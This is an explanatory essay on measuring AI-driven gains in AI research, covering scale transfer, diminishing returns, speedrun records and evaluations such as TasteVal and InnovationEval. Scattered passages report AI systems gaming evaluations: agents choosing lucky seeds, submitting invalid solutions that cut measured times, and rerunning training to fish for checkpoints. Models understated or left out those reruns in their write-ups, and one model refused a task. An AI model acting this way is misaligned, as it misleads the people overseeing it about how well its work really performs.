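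*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the shrinking gains in the earlier study. The team used similar models and derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a model grows. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, kept a gain of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the gain quickly disappeared. Even scaling Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW cut its gain at the largest size to below 1.1x.

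Bad tuning can hide a gain as well as create one. Wen and colleagues had adjusted Muon's learning rate for larger models but kept its weight decay fixed. Qiu and colleagues found that a fixed weight decay works for AdamW but can be far from ideal for Muon, which may explain part of the disagreement. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computing needed.

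These studies suggest that Muon keeps an advantage over a well-tuned AdamW at larger model sizes, but that the advantage is usually well below 2x. At 12 billion parameters, a constant gain of 1.4x would be far above both curves in the table.

### Changes to the model's design

Researchers had found similar problems with other kinds of improvement. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. They tested them all in the same program, on models of about 220 million parameters, and found that most brought no improvement. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) compared optimizers and other ways of making training more efficient on two older types of language model, and found that a well-tuned AdamW optimizer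 remained competitive.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated Narang's exercise with 19 newer changes (their count of 20 includes the unmodified model). At 1.2 billion parameters, only two changes gave an improvement that survived a correction for multiple testing. For one of these, HybridNorm, training broke down at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds. The team used the same settings for every change, so HybridNorm or some of the other failed changes might have worked with better settings.

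Training runs at 3 billion parameters finished for seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful at 1.2 billion. All seven still helped, but their ranking changed so much that the results at 1.2 billion did not predict which would help most.

The choice of measure also mattered. One change to the attention layers raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score on 12 tests by 16 percentage points. In a search that measured only loss, the change would have looked nearly harmless.

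### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that two major sources of past gains in training efficiency brought substantially larger gains at large scale than at small scale. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The other was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text.

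As a result, developers who kept building models at the frontier of computing power gained a factor in the tens of thousands from better algorithms. For developers of smaller models, the gains were much closer to those from better hardware.

The measured rate of progress depends on the size of the experiment used to measure it. Suppose a new method gives a 2x gain in a small experiment, and the gain grows by a factor of 1.6 each time computing power rises tenfold. With a million times as much computing power, the gain is 2 × 1.6⁶, or about 34x. The method is the same in both cases, so neither number alone describes how good it is.

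There is evidence against a large effect of this kind. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, tested statistical models in which the benefit of better algorithms changes with scale, and found the effect negligible. But the study relied on existing results, in which newer language models also tend to be larger, so the effects of size and time are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues' specific comparisons are better suited to detecting the effect, although their largest figures depend on extrapolation.

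The disagreement matters for forecasts. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that better algorithms add the same amount of capability at every level of computing power. If they instead help more at higher levels, developers with more chips benefit more from the same discovery. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing power to exploit them. Even a sudden leap in algorithm quality would then have a limited effect until the developer had more chips.

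### Methods found by AI agents

An Anthropic experiment took methods that AI agents had found on small models and tested them on new tasks, then on a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. They scored the methods on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

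The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had 0.5 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The scores came from data the models had not trained on, but the winner's curse is still a concern because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and some picked random seeds that happened to score well.

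The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging computer code, still twice the human baseline's score. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

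A test in Anthropic's production training system, with Claude Sonnet 4, produced an improvement of only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the test used the agents' most effective method, which had scored 0.97, but according to the full report it used one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. The test therefore doesn't show that the 0.97 method fails at production scale. The researchers suspect that they used too simple a way of getting the larger model's initial opinions, which the tested method needs. Because they tried only one method, the result suggests that small-scale gains may not transfer to larger models, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

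A later Anthropic study had more success. Claude searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small models, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 search directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so the methods didn't have to transfer from a smaller model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. This was practical because each attempt only adjusted an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

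### Why separate gains don't multiply

Two changes that each give a 1.2x gain give 1.44x together only if the second still gives 1.2x after the first is in place. Often it doesn't, because both changes fix the same problem. For example, tuning AdamW's learning rate gives 2x over the GPT-3 recipe, and a new optimizer may also give 2x over that recipe, but doing both is unlikely to give 4x.

Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, 60 of them in the attention layers. A change that halves the attention time cuts the step to 70 milliseconds, a 1.43x speedup. If another change also halves attention time, but by removing the same wasted work, the two together still give 1.43x, while multiplying their separate speedups would give 2.04x.

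Multiplying can also underestimate the combined gain. If the other change halves the time spent on everything except attention, its gain alone is 1.25x. Together the two changes cut the step to 50 milliseconds, a gain of 2x, but multiplying their separate gains gives only 1.79x.

Zhao and colleagues tested some combinations of changes. One change to attention, QK-Norm, raised the average test score by 0.53 percentage points, and another, Selective Attention, raised it by 0.45. Together they raised it by 0.23, not the 0.98 expected if the gains added up. The shortfall is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. At 1.2 billion parameters, all three combinations that included QK-Norm scored slightly lower than QK-Norm alone. But one of them, which used a different activation function (the step that decides how strongly each unit responds), scored highest at 3 billion.

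Gains are more likely to add up when the changes affect different parts of the system. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes a better way to handle scale vectors, small sets of parameters that adjust the strength of signals inside a model. The method lowered the final loss by 0.016 to 0.019 even in models that already used Muon, probably because those models still use AdamW to train the scale vectors, so the two improvements hardly overlap. The safest way to find the combined gain is to train with all the changes at once, as Karpathy did with the agent's 20 changes to nanochat.

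### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the compute needed for training grows with the square of that size. Training a model with 1.2 billion parameters then takes about 85 times as much compute as training one with 130 million.

| Check, in order | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the old and new methods with fresh seeds | A lucky run |
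| Tune the old method as thoroughly as the new one | A weak baseline |
| Train both to the end, then compare running time and test scores as well as loss | A temporary lead, hidden overhead, or a lower loss that doesn't help in practice |
| Try other data and another model design at the same size | A trick that works only where someone found it |
| Add the change to the best current recipe | Overlap with improvements already in use |
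| Train at three or more sizes, retuning both methods as they grow | A gain that shrinks with size, or poor settings that make it seem to |
| Run the complete recipe as close to full size as the budget allows | Instability or other problems that appear only in large models |

Tuning has to come before the comparison across model sizes. Otherwise, a gain that seems to grow with model size may only mean that the old method's settings suit larger models less well. Testing at a larger size matters even after good results at smaller ones, since HybridNorm passed at 1.2 billion parameters and failed at 3 billion.

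Testing ideas on small models first rejects those that help only at large scale. A developer can miss fewer of them by reserving some computing power for ideas it has good reason to think will improve with model size, and testing those on larger models even if their early results are poor.

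## Easy improvements and diminishing returns

Even a gain that passes all these checks is a poor guide to later gains. A search for improvements tends to find the easy ones first, so the early finds are not representative of what remains. This effect is strongest for a new kind of searcher, because nobody has yet used up the improvements that are particularly easy for it.

AI agents search for improvements differently from human researchers. An agent can try hundreds of small changes in two days, as Karpathy's autoresearch did with nanochat, and few engineers have the patience for that. Easy improvements for an agent can therefore include changes that experts never got round to trying, but the agent may be unable to find an idea that seems natural to an expert.

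### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty treat improvements as apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them. An AI agent picks faster, but only from the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples that are still there. The part that begins with λ counts the low apples, which both pick. The rest counts the high apples, which only the human can pick. Both parts shrink exponentially because a picker finds a fixed fraction of the remaining apples within reach per unit of time, and so finds fewer as the tree empties.

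Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds each of those at a rate of 1 a week, while a human can reach all of the apples and finds each at a rate of 0.1 a week. In one week the agent finds 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of the apples within its reach, which is 19% of all the apples. The human finds 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, of all the apples.

| Time spent | Agent alone | Human alone | Agent ÷ human |
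|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4% | 1.4% | 2.8 |
| 1 week | 19% | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 4 weeks | 29% | 33% | 0.9 |
| 10 weeks | 30% | 63% | 0.5 |

Someone who saw only the first week would conclude that the agent is twice as productive as the human. If they expected it to keep finding 19% of the remaining apples every week, they would predict that it would find 88% of the apples in ten weeks, but it finds only 30%. A one-day trial would mislead them even more.

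The human catches up after about 3.4 weeks, when each has found 29%. In the same time, two humans would find 50% between them, but two agents would find only 30%, because the second agent mostly looks for apples that the first has already picked.

Agents can find at most 30% of the apples, no matter how many agents there are. A human alone would find that many in 3.6 weeks, so an agent working alongside a human saves at most 3.6 weeks, however long the project lasts. In ten weeks, the pair finds 74% of the apples. The human alone would need 13.6 weeks, so the speedup is 1.36x. Over a year, the speedup falls to 1.07x.

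An agent's results also depend on who worked on the problem before. In the model, humans pick high and low apples at the same rate, so a new agent can still take 30% of whatever they leave, but an earlier agent of the same kind leaves it almost nothing. So the same agent can do well on code that only humans have optimised and badly on code that other agents have already worked through.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate the agents' reach only loosely, giving both about a week and about a month of professional work for March 2026. Their model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need and the help AI gives human researchers, which may speed up their work for as long as they have it.

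### Two years of NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a good test of these ideas because contestants have published every record since May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies each record by the depth and origin of its idea. For example, it counts a software library upgrade as shallow and the Muon optimizer as a breakthrough.

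Most of the gain came from easy ideas. Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21x, and deeper changes multiply that by only about 1.5x. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x, those they adapted 3.0x, and those they invented 1.6x. The inventions also mostly came later. Muon was the only one among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

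Human contestants also made the easiest improvements first. In a July follow-up, METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour before record 19 and about $2,500, or 16 hours, afterwards. Extrapolating from the early records would have underestimated the later cost by a factor of more than 12. However, the early figure is artificially low because it leaves out the work of inventing the ideas that contestants borrowed.

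After that step, the effort required stayed roughly flat while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR based this finding on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, so the evidence is weak. But the finding fits the apple-picking model, in which a given amount of human work always removes the same percentage of what remains.

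Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each time alongside a human. One agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that humans had missed for months. None of the four reached METR's "deep" category, and none was an invention. But four records are too few to show that agents find only easy improvements. If a third of recent records are inventions, four chosen at random would include none about 20% of the time.

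METR's July experiment was a more direct test. It ran six AI models on record 78, which took about 85.6 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on model use and computing. After METR repeated the timings to remove lucky results, Claude Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5%, GPT-5.5 about 1%, and two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, nothing. The agents typically made quick progress and then levelled off.

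METR summarises such a curve by its *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR put the horizon at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If a 1% improvement costs a human $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

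The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". About 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes the maintainer would have accepted. The experiment may understate what the agents could do, because METR's setup spent most of the money on experiments, probably wastefully. Record 78 also included earlier improvements by other agents, which would have used up some of the easy gains.

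### A stronger model on the CIFAR speedrun

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In the CIFAR speedrun, contestants race to train a network on a single chip to classify them with 94% accuracy. An AI system from Hiverge held the record at 1.98 seconds, down from 2.59. In July 2026, researchers gave Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each to beat the record without internet access.

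Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed. When the researchers started them from the older 2.59-second program instead, the models improved it, but mostly by shortening a training schedule that the researchers had made slightly too long. The models' other gains came mainly from adjusting settings.

Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, an efficiency gain of 1.08x. It trained the network on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then 28 by 28, and finally the full 32 by 32. Small images carry less information, so the network needed slightly more training, but the early steps took much less compute. Four of Fable 5's five attempts used some form of this idea, so it didn't find it by luck. The researchers timed the best version 200 times. All three models also submitted some invalid solutions, which shortened the measured time without making training more efficient. These made Fable 5's improvement look about three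 times as large, and the 1.08x excludes them.

The technique was common in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR records. In METR's terms it was an adapted idea rather than an invention, though it went well beyond adjusting settings. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had also considered it, but neither had the judgement to test it. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that an existing program already worked this way.

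This is what the apple-picking model predicts when a taller picker arrives, but a single technique in one contest can't show how many more improvements Fable 5 could find. Longer runs give some indication. In Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5's progress slowed sharply but did not stop. It removed 280 training steps in the first 24 hours and another 284 over the next 7.7 days. At its first-day pace, it would have removed more than 2,400 of the 3,290 steps instead of 564. None of the 18 models in that test found a fundamentally new method.

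### The returns to research in a whole field

Diminishing returns also affect whole fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept adding researchers.

In their Forethought report on an intelligence explosion, Eth and Davidson describe these returns with *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling in capability takes twice as much research as the last.

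When humans do the research, a low r just means that progress requires more and more hiring. A low r matters more once AI does all the research, because better software then amounts to a larger research staff. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for four doublings if the first takes a month |
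|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4x | 2x | 15 months |
| 1 | 2x | 1x | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.41x | 0.71x | 2.6 months |

Progress slows down if r is below 1 and keeps speeding up if r is above 1, at least until the software approaches some physical limit. Forethought cites estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For AI software in general, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4. If the supply of chips stays fixed, they guess 0.5 to 2, which covers every outcome in the table, from a rapid slowdown to an explosion.

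Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* why better estimates are hard to get. They assume software quality has improved at a constant rate because nobody has a good year-by-year measure of it. Research effort is also hard to measure. One method counts published papers on language processing, but this misses ideas from other fields, such as a design feature of language models that came from work on image recognition.

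Their alternative uses OpenAI's growth since late 2022. The company's spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about 3-fold a year. They give computing two-thirds of the weight, which yields an r of about 0.96. If efficiency had improved 3.3-fold a year, r would be above 1. The data are far too imprecise to distinguish between these two rates, and the method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on.

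In the NanoGPT speedrun, the estimate of r depends heavily on which past work is counted. By METR's estimates, contestants had put in about $50,000 of labour by record 19 and $250,000 by April 2026, so effort doubled 2.3 times. Over the same period, training became 2.3 times as fast, which is 1.2 doublings and gives an r of about 0.5. But if the published research that contestants drew on was worth another $500,000, total effort rose only from $550,000 to $750,000, and r is about 2.7.

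The need for computing power adds further uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard economic formula in which extra researchers still help when the number of chips is fixed, but much less. Using this formula cuts each of their estimates to a third of its original value, which puts them all below 1. Other assumptions about how well researchers can make up for scarce chips would give different estimates.

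Even a precise estimate of r from past research might not apply to AI agents. The estimate relies on a single number for the state of knowledge, and that number could be the same whether humans have made easy and hard improvements evenly or agents have used up the easy ones.

### Why the gains might continue

The ceiling in the apple-picking model depends on the agent, and stronger models can reach higher. If the agent's reach in the earlier example rises from 30% to 60%, the human work it can replace grows from 3.6 weeks to 9.2 weeks. At 100% there is no ceiling, and the agent permanently stays ten times as fast as the human.

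Mathematics is an example of how quickly AI's reach can grow. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI as "knocking off the easiest" of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. AI had by then helped to solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred remained. By August 2026, AI had helped to resolve problems on much more selective lists, including the Jacobian conjecture.

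New discoveries can also make further easy improvements possible. In October 2026 the NanoGPT record fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the new approach, which gives the model hints retrieved using n-grams, short sequences of words or word fragments. This sixfold gain is larger than all the others since the start of 2025 combined, most of which saved less than 3% each. Even before it, the record had more than halved since March, falling about twice as fast as in the previous 15 months. We can't tell from the times alone how much of this was due to AI, but they do show that large gains can still follow a long run of small ones.

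Frequent releases can make separate jumps look like steady progress. Suppose a new model arrives every two months and raises the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach by ten percentage points. Each release sets off a burst of improvements that fades within weeks, but someone who checks twice a year sees a smooth rise. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth partly for this reason. The pace of progress then depends on how fast the agents' reach grows, and very little on how fast they make the improvements already within reach.

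The improvements may also help build the next model. Suppose ten more points of reach give the agents another 8% of the apples, and each 1% of apples adds 1.5 points to the next model's reach. The next model then gains 12 points, the one after it gains 14.4, and progress speeds up without human help. If each 1% of apples adds only 1 point, the gains shrink from 10 points to 8, then 6.4, and never total more than 50. Nobody has measured these quantities well. In a July note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the chain, and says a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

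### Telling a jump from an acceleration

A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration can look the same at first. Suppose AI models normally gain 10 points a year on an ability index. A jump might add 5 points at once and leave the yearly gain at 10, while an acceleration might raise the yearly gain to 15. Either way, the models are up 15 points after one year. After three years, they are up 35 points with the jump and 45 with the acceleration. The recent shift in Anthropic's capability trend could be either.

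Epoch AI looks for acceleration by fitting several curves to older data and checking which best predicts data left out of the fit. This guards against choosing a curve just because it fits the past. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But a new type of model can cause a one-time jump, and a few years of data may not be enough to rule that out.

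METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026) searched public records for a change of pace around January 2026. It found no clear change in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including NanoGPT, CIFAR-10 and the chess program Stockfish. This finding dates from August, before the large drop in the NanoGPT record. AI companies may also be keeping similar discoveries to themselves.

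Reports of security flaws, by contrast, had risen sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. Records show that AI helped find 15 of the 36, and 12 of those 15 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The increase may come from a backlog of flaws that were easy to find. If so, the numbers should fall once AI has searched the existing code, unless stronger models start finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

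Experiments could settle the question faster than waiting. A company could run an AI model on its training code until the model stopped finding improvements, let people or a stronger model improve the code, and then run the original model again. If the original model then found many new improvements, the changes made in between must have made them possible. If only the stronger model could find more, progress would depend on models becoming able to find improvements that earlier ones could not.

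The most useful record would show the cost of each 1% improvement over several generations of models, including spending on computing and failed attempts. If AI had caused only a one-time jump, the cost would return to its old level once the easy gains were gone, whereas in a lasting acceleration it would stay low between releases. AI companies could publish these figures without revealing the improvements.

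## Tests of AI systems against expert researchers

Beating a speed record shows that an AI system can improve a program, but the people who set the record had different tools, budgets and amounts of time. To compare AI systems with researchers, a test has to give both the same problem and resources. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for part of *research taste*, the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It fixes the problem in advance, so it tests only the design and interpretation of experiments.

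### The design of TasteVal

TasteVal has eight tasks from areas such as choosing training text, training small language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published a similar task they had left out of the test. In that task, the participant picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of uncleaned web text in nine languages. The score is how well a small model predicts clean text after training on that selection.

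Participants describe each experiment in words. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. Every participant, human or AI, uses the same agent, so nobody gains an advantage by being a better programmer. This arrangement doesn't seem to hurt models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it both designed and coded the experiments as when it directed a separate coding agent.

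An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Participants can see how their solutions score on one set of data, but their final score comes from a hidden set. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 AI models, with six attempts per task.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of the researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. They were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

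### How the compute multiplier works

TasteVal's main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the chip time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. It is like an efficiency gain, but it compares two experimenters instead of two training methods.

Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They count all 40 hours for the weaker attempt, but only the time taken to first reach that score for the stronger one. Suppose the expert finishes with 80 points. If a model first reaches 80 after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2x. If another model finishes with only 60 points, which the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25x.

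A model's overall compute multiplier is the geometric mean over its runs on each task and then over the tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed a bit less than half the chip time to match the best expert. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

The measure does not account for how much a model reasons. A model can reason for any length of time while the chip is idle, up to the 120-hour limit. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29x at its highest, so its multiplier means little unless the setting is also given.

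If models were compared only with experts, every model that finished below the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier, and a model that passed the expert's best score would get no credit for how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units. The 2.3x figure depends partly on these conversions, and the conversion rates between neighbouring reference points varied up to ninefold from task to task.

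### Two trends from the same runs

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14.0 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how quickly the participants reached them. They set a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the best expert's result at 1. On this scale, models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear change in the trend. That is 1.8-fold growth per year, compared with 16-fold for the compute multiplier at its recent rate.

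| AI model | Final score (best expert = 1) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.22 | 0.07x |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.28x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.01 | 0.84x |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 2.30x |

From o1 to GPT-5.2, the score and the multiplier rose by similar factors, 3.2 and 4 respectively. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the score rose only 1.6-fold while the multiplier rose 8.2-fold.

The two measures can diverge like this because of diminishing returns. Late in an attempt, a small improvement in the score takes many hours, so a model that scores slightly higher may have saved a lot of time. In the following invented example, four models are released at equal intervals, and each scores 26% higher than the one before.

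| Model | Final score | Time the expert needs to reach that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 5 hours | 0.13x |
| B | 0.63 | 7.5 hours | 0.19x |
| C | 0.79 | 15 hours | 0.38x |
| D | 1.00 | 40 hours | 1.00x |

The scores grow at a constant rate, but the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.5, then 2, then 2.7. A plot of the multiplier alone would show an acceleration that comes entirely from the shape of the expert's progress.

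TasteVal's averages fit this pattern. They imply that the expert needed about 3 hours to match o1's final score and 11 hours to match GPT-5.2's. The expert's score therefore roughly tripled in those 8 hours, then took another 29 hours to rise from 0.70 to 1. Some of the apparent acceleration since December may reflect newer models reaching the range where the expert's score rose slowly. Consistent with this, the doubling time gets longer when Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the attempts short, although it stays within the original confidence interval for cutoffs of 10 hours or more.

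The typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in many other tests of the faster trend, such as dropping the newest models or comparing every model directly with the experts. This is good evidence that the compute multiplier began growing faster, but it doesn't show whether a different measure would have.

The final scores don't rule out an acceleration either. The most likely date for a break in their trend was also December 2025, and a break that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. With so few models, a modest acceleration could easily go undetected.

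A company that is short of chips can use the compute multiplier to estimate how much chip time a better experimenter would save. The final score is more relevant if the company wants to know how much better its results would be with the same chips. Neither measure gives the progress multiplier, because both leave out the choice of problems and much of the rest of research.

The compute multiplier does have the advantage of not depending on how a benchmark scales its scores. As *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, we can usually use a benchmark to rank models but not to measure how many times better one is than another. If TasteVal reported the square of each final score, the ranking would be the same but the doubling time would fall from 14.6 months to 7.3. The compute multiplier would not change, because it depends only on when one attempt overtakes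 another. An hour of chip time also means the same thing on every task, unlike a score of 1.14.

This makes the multiplier convenient for forecasters. When Jaffe and Sherburn put its recent growth into the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI will reach superintelligence, the median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as in their tests, and that the ability to choose problems improves just as quickly. It also assumes that the recent trend, which is based on less than a year of models, will continue.

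### What eight tasks and 24 experts can support

Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its 2.3x figure is based on the other seven. Scoring everyone on those seven gives 2.25x.

The confidence interval is wide mainly because the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn computed it by repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks from the originals, allowing repeats, and then drawing random runs within each task. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

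A single task can have a large effect on the average. If a model had a multiplier of 1.5x on seven tasks and 30x on the eighth, the geometric mean would be 2.2x. More runs on the same tasks would do little to reduce this effect. Halving the interval's width on a ratio scale, to roughly 1.6 to 3.2, would take about 32 tasks.

Averaging over tasks can give a different result from averaging over runs. Suppose a model has a compute multiplier of 4x in each of ten runs on one task and 0.25x in each of two runs on another. The geometric mean of all twelve runs is 2.5x, only because the first task has more runs. Giving each task equal weight yields 1x. TasteVal has the same number of runs for every task, so both methods give the same compute multiplier. But treating Opus 5.5's 42 runs as 42 independent pieces of evidence would make the interval much too narrow, because runs on one task share whatever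 makes that task easy or hard for AI.

The interval also doesn't account for a poor choice of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and required each to run on one chip and have a score that a program could compute quickly. The results support the claim that Opus 5.5 does better than their expert baseline on tasks of this kind, but they are much weaker evidence about research on thousands of chips.

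The best expert's score on each task is a demanding baseline. With 24 experts and eight tasks, it is the best of about three attempts on average. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of three beats the average expert by about 0.85 standard deviations. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each model's results over six runs instead of taking the best, so the comparison favours the humans. The baseline would be even higher with more experts, since the best of ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average.

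The baseline is also noisy, because it rests on one attempt per task, and it is subject to the winner's curse. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the experts' results as fixed when they calculate their interval, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which experts they recruited. Another group of experts might have produced a baseline noticeably easier or harder to beat.

The experts also had to get used to the format. An automatic monitor rejected between five and six of their experiment descriptions per attempt, mostly for leaving out details, compared with about one every two attempts for Opus 5.5. The rejections used no chip time and became much rarer as the experts gained experience. They may still have left the experts less time to think, though no expert reached the time limit.

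These problems affect the size of the multiplier more than its growth. If the experts had been twice as efficient, every model's multiplier would be about half as large, but the doubling time would be the same. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

The trend in METR's *time horizons* is also less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation in the analysis changed their doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that grows with task difficulty might still distort the trend. For instance, if METR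 gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short and the trend would be wrong. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### Research that is harder to score

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI system can make a discovery of its own. The target was SDPO, a recently published training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the models had never seen the SDPO paper. The models had to find a new method that improved on a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access.

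Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by borrowing from methods it already knew. Its method also slowed training, and it achieved only 15% when compared at similar running times and without the gains from repeated runs.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Epoch then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of them matched the original result, so the models also had difficulty carrying out a good idea.

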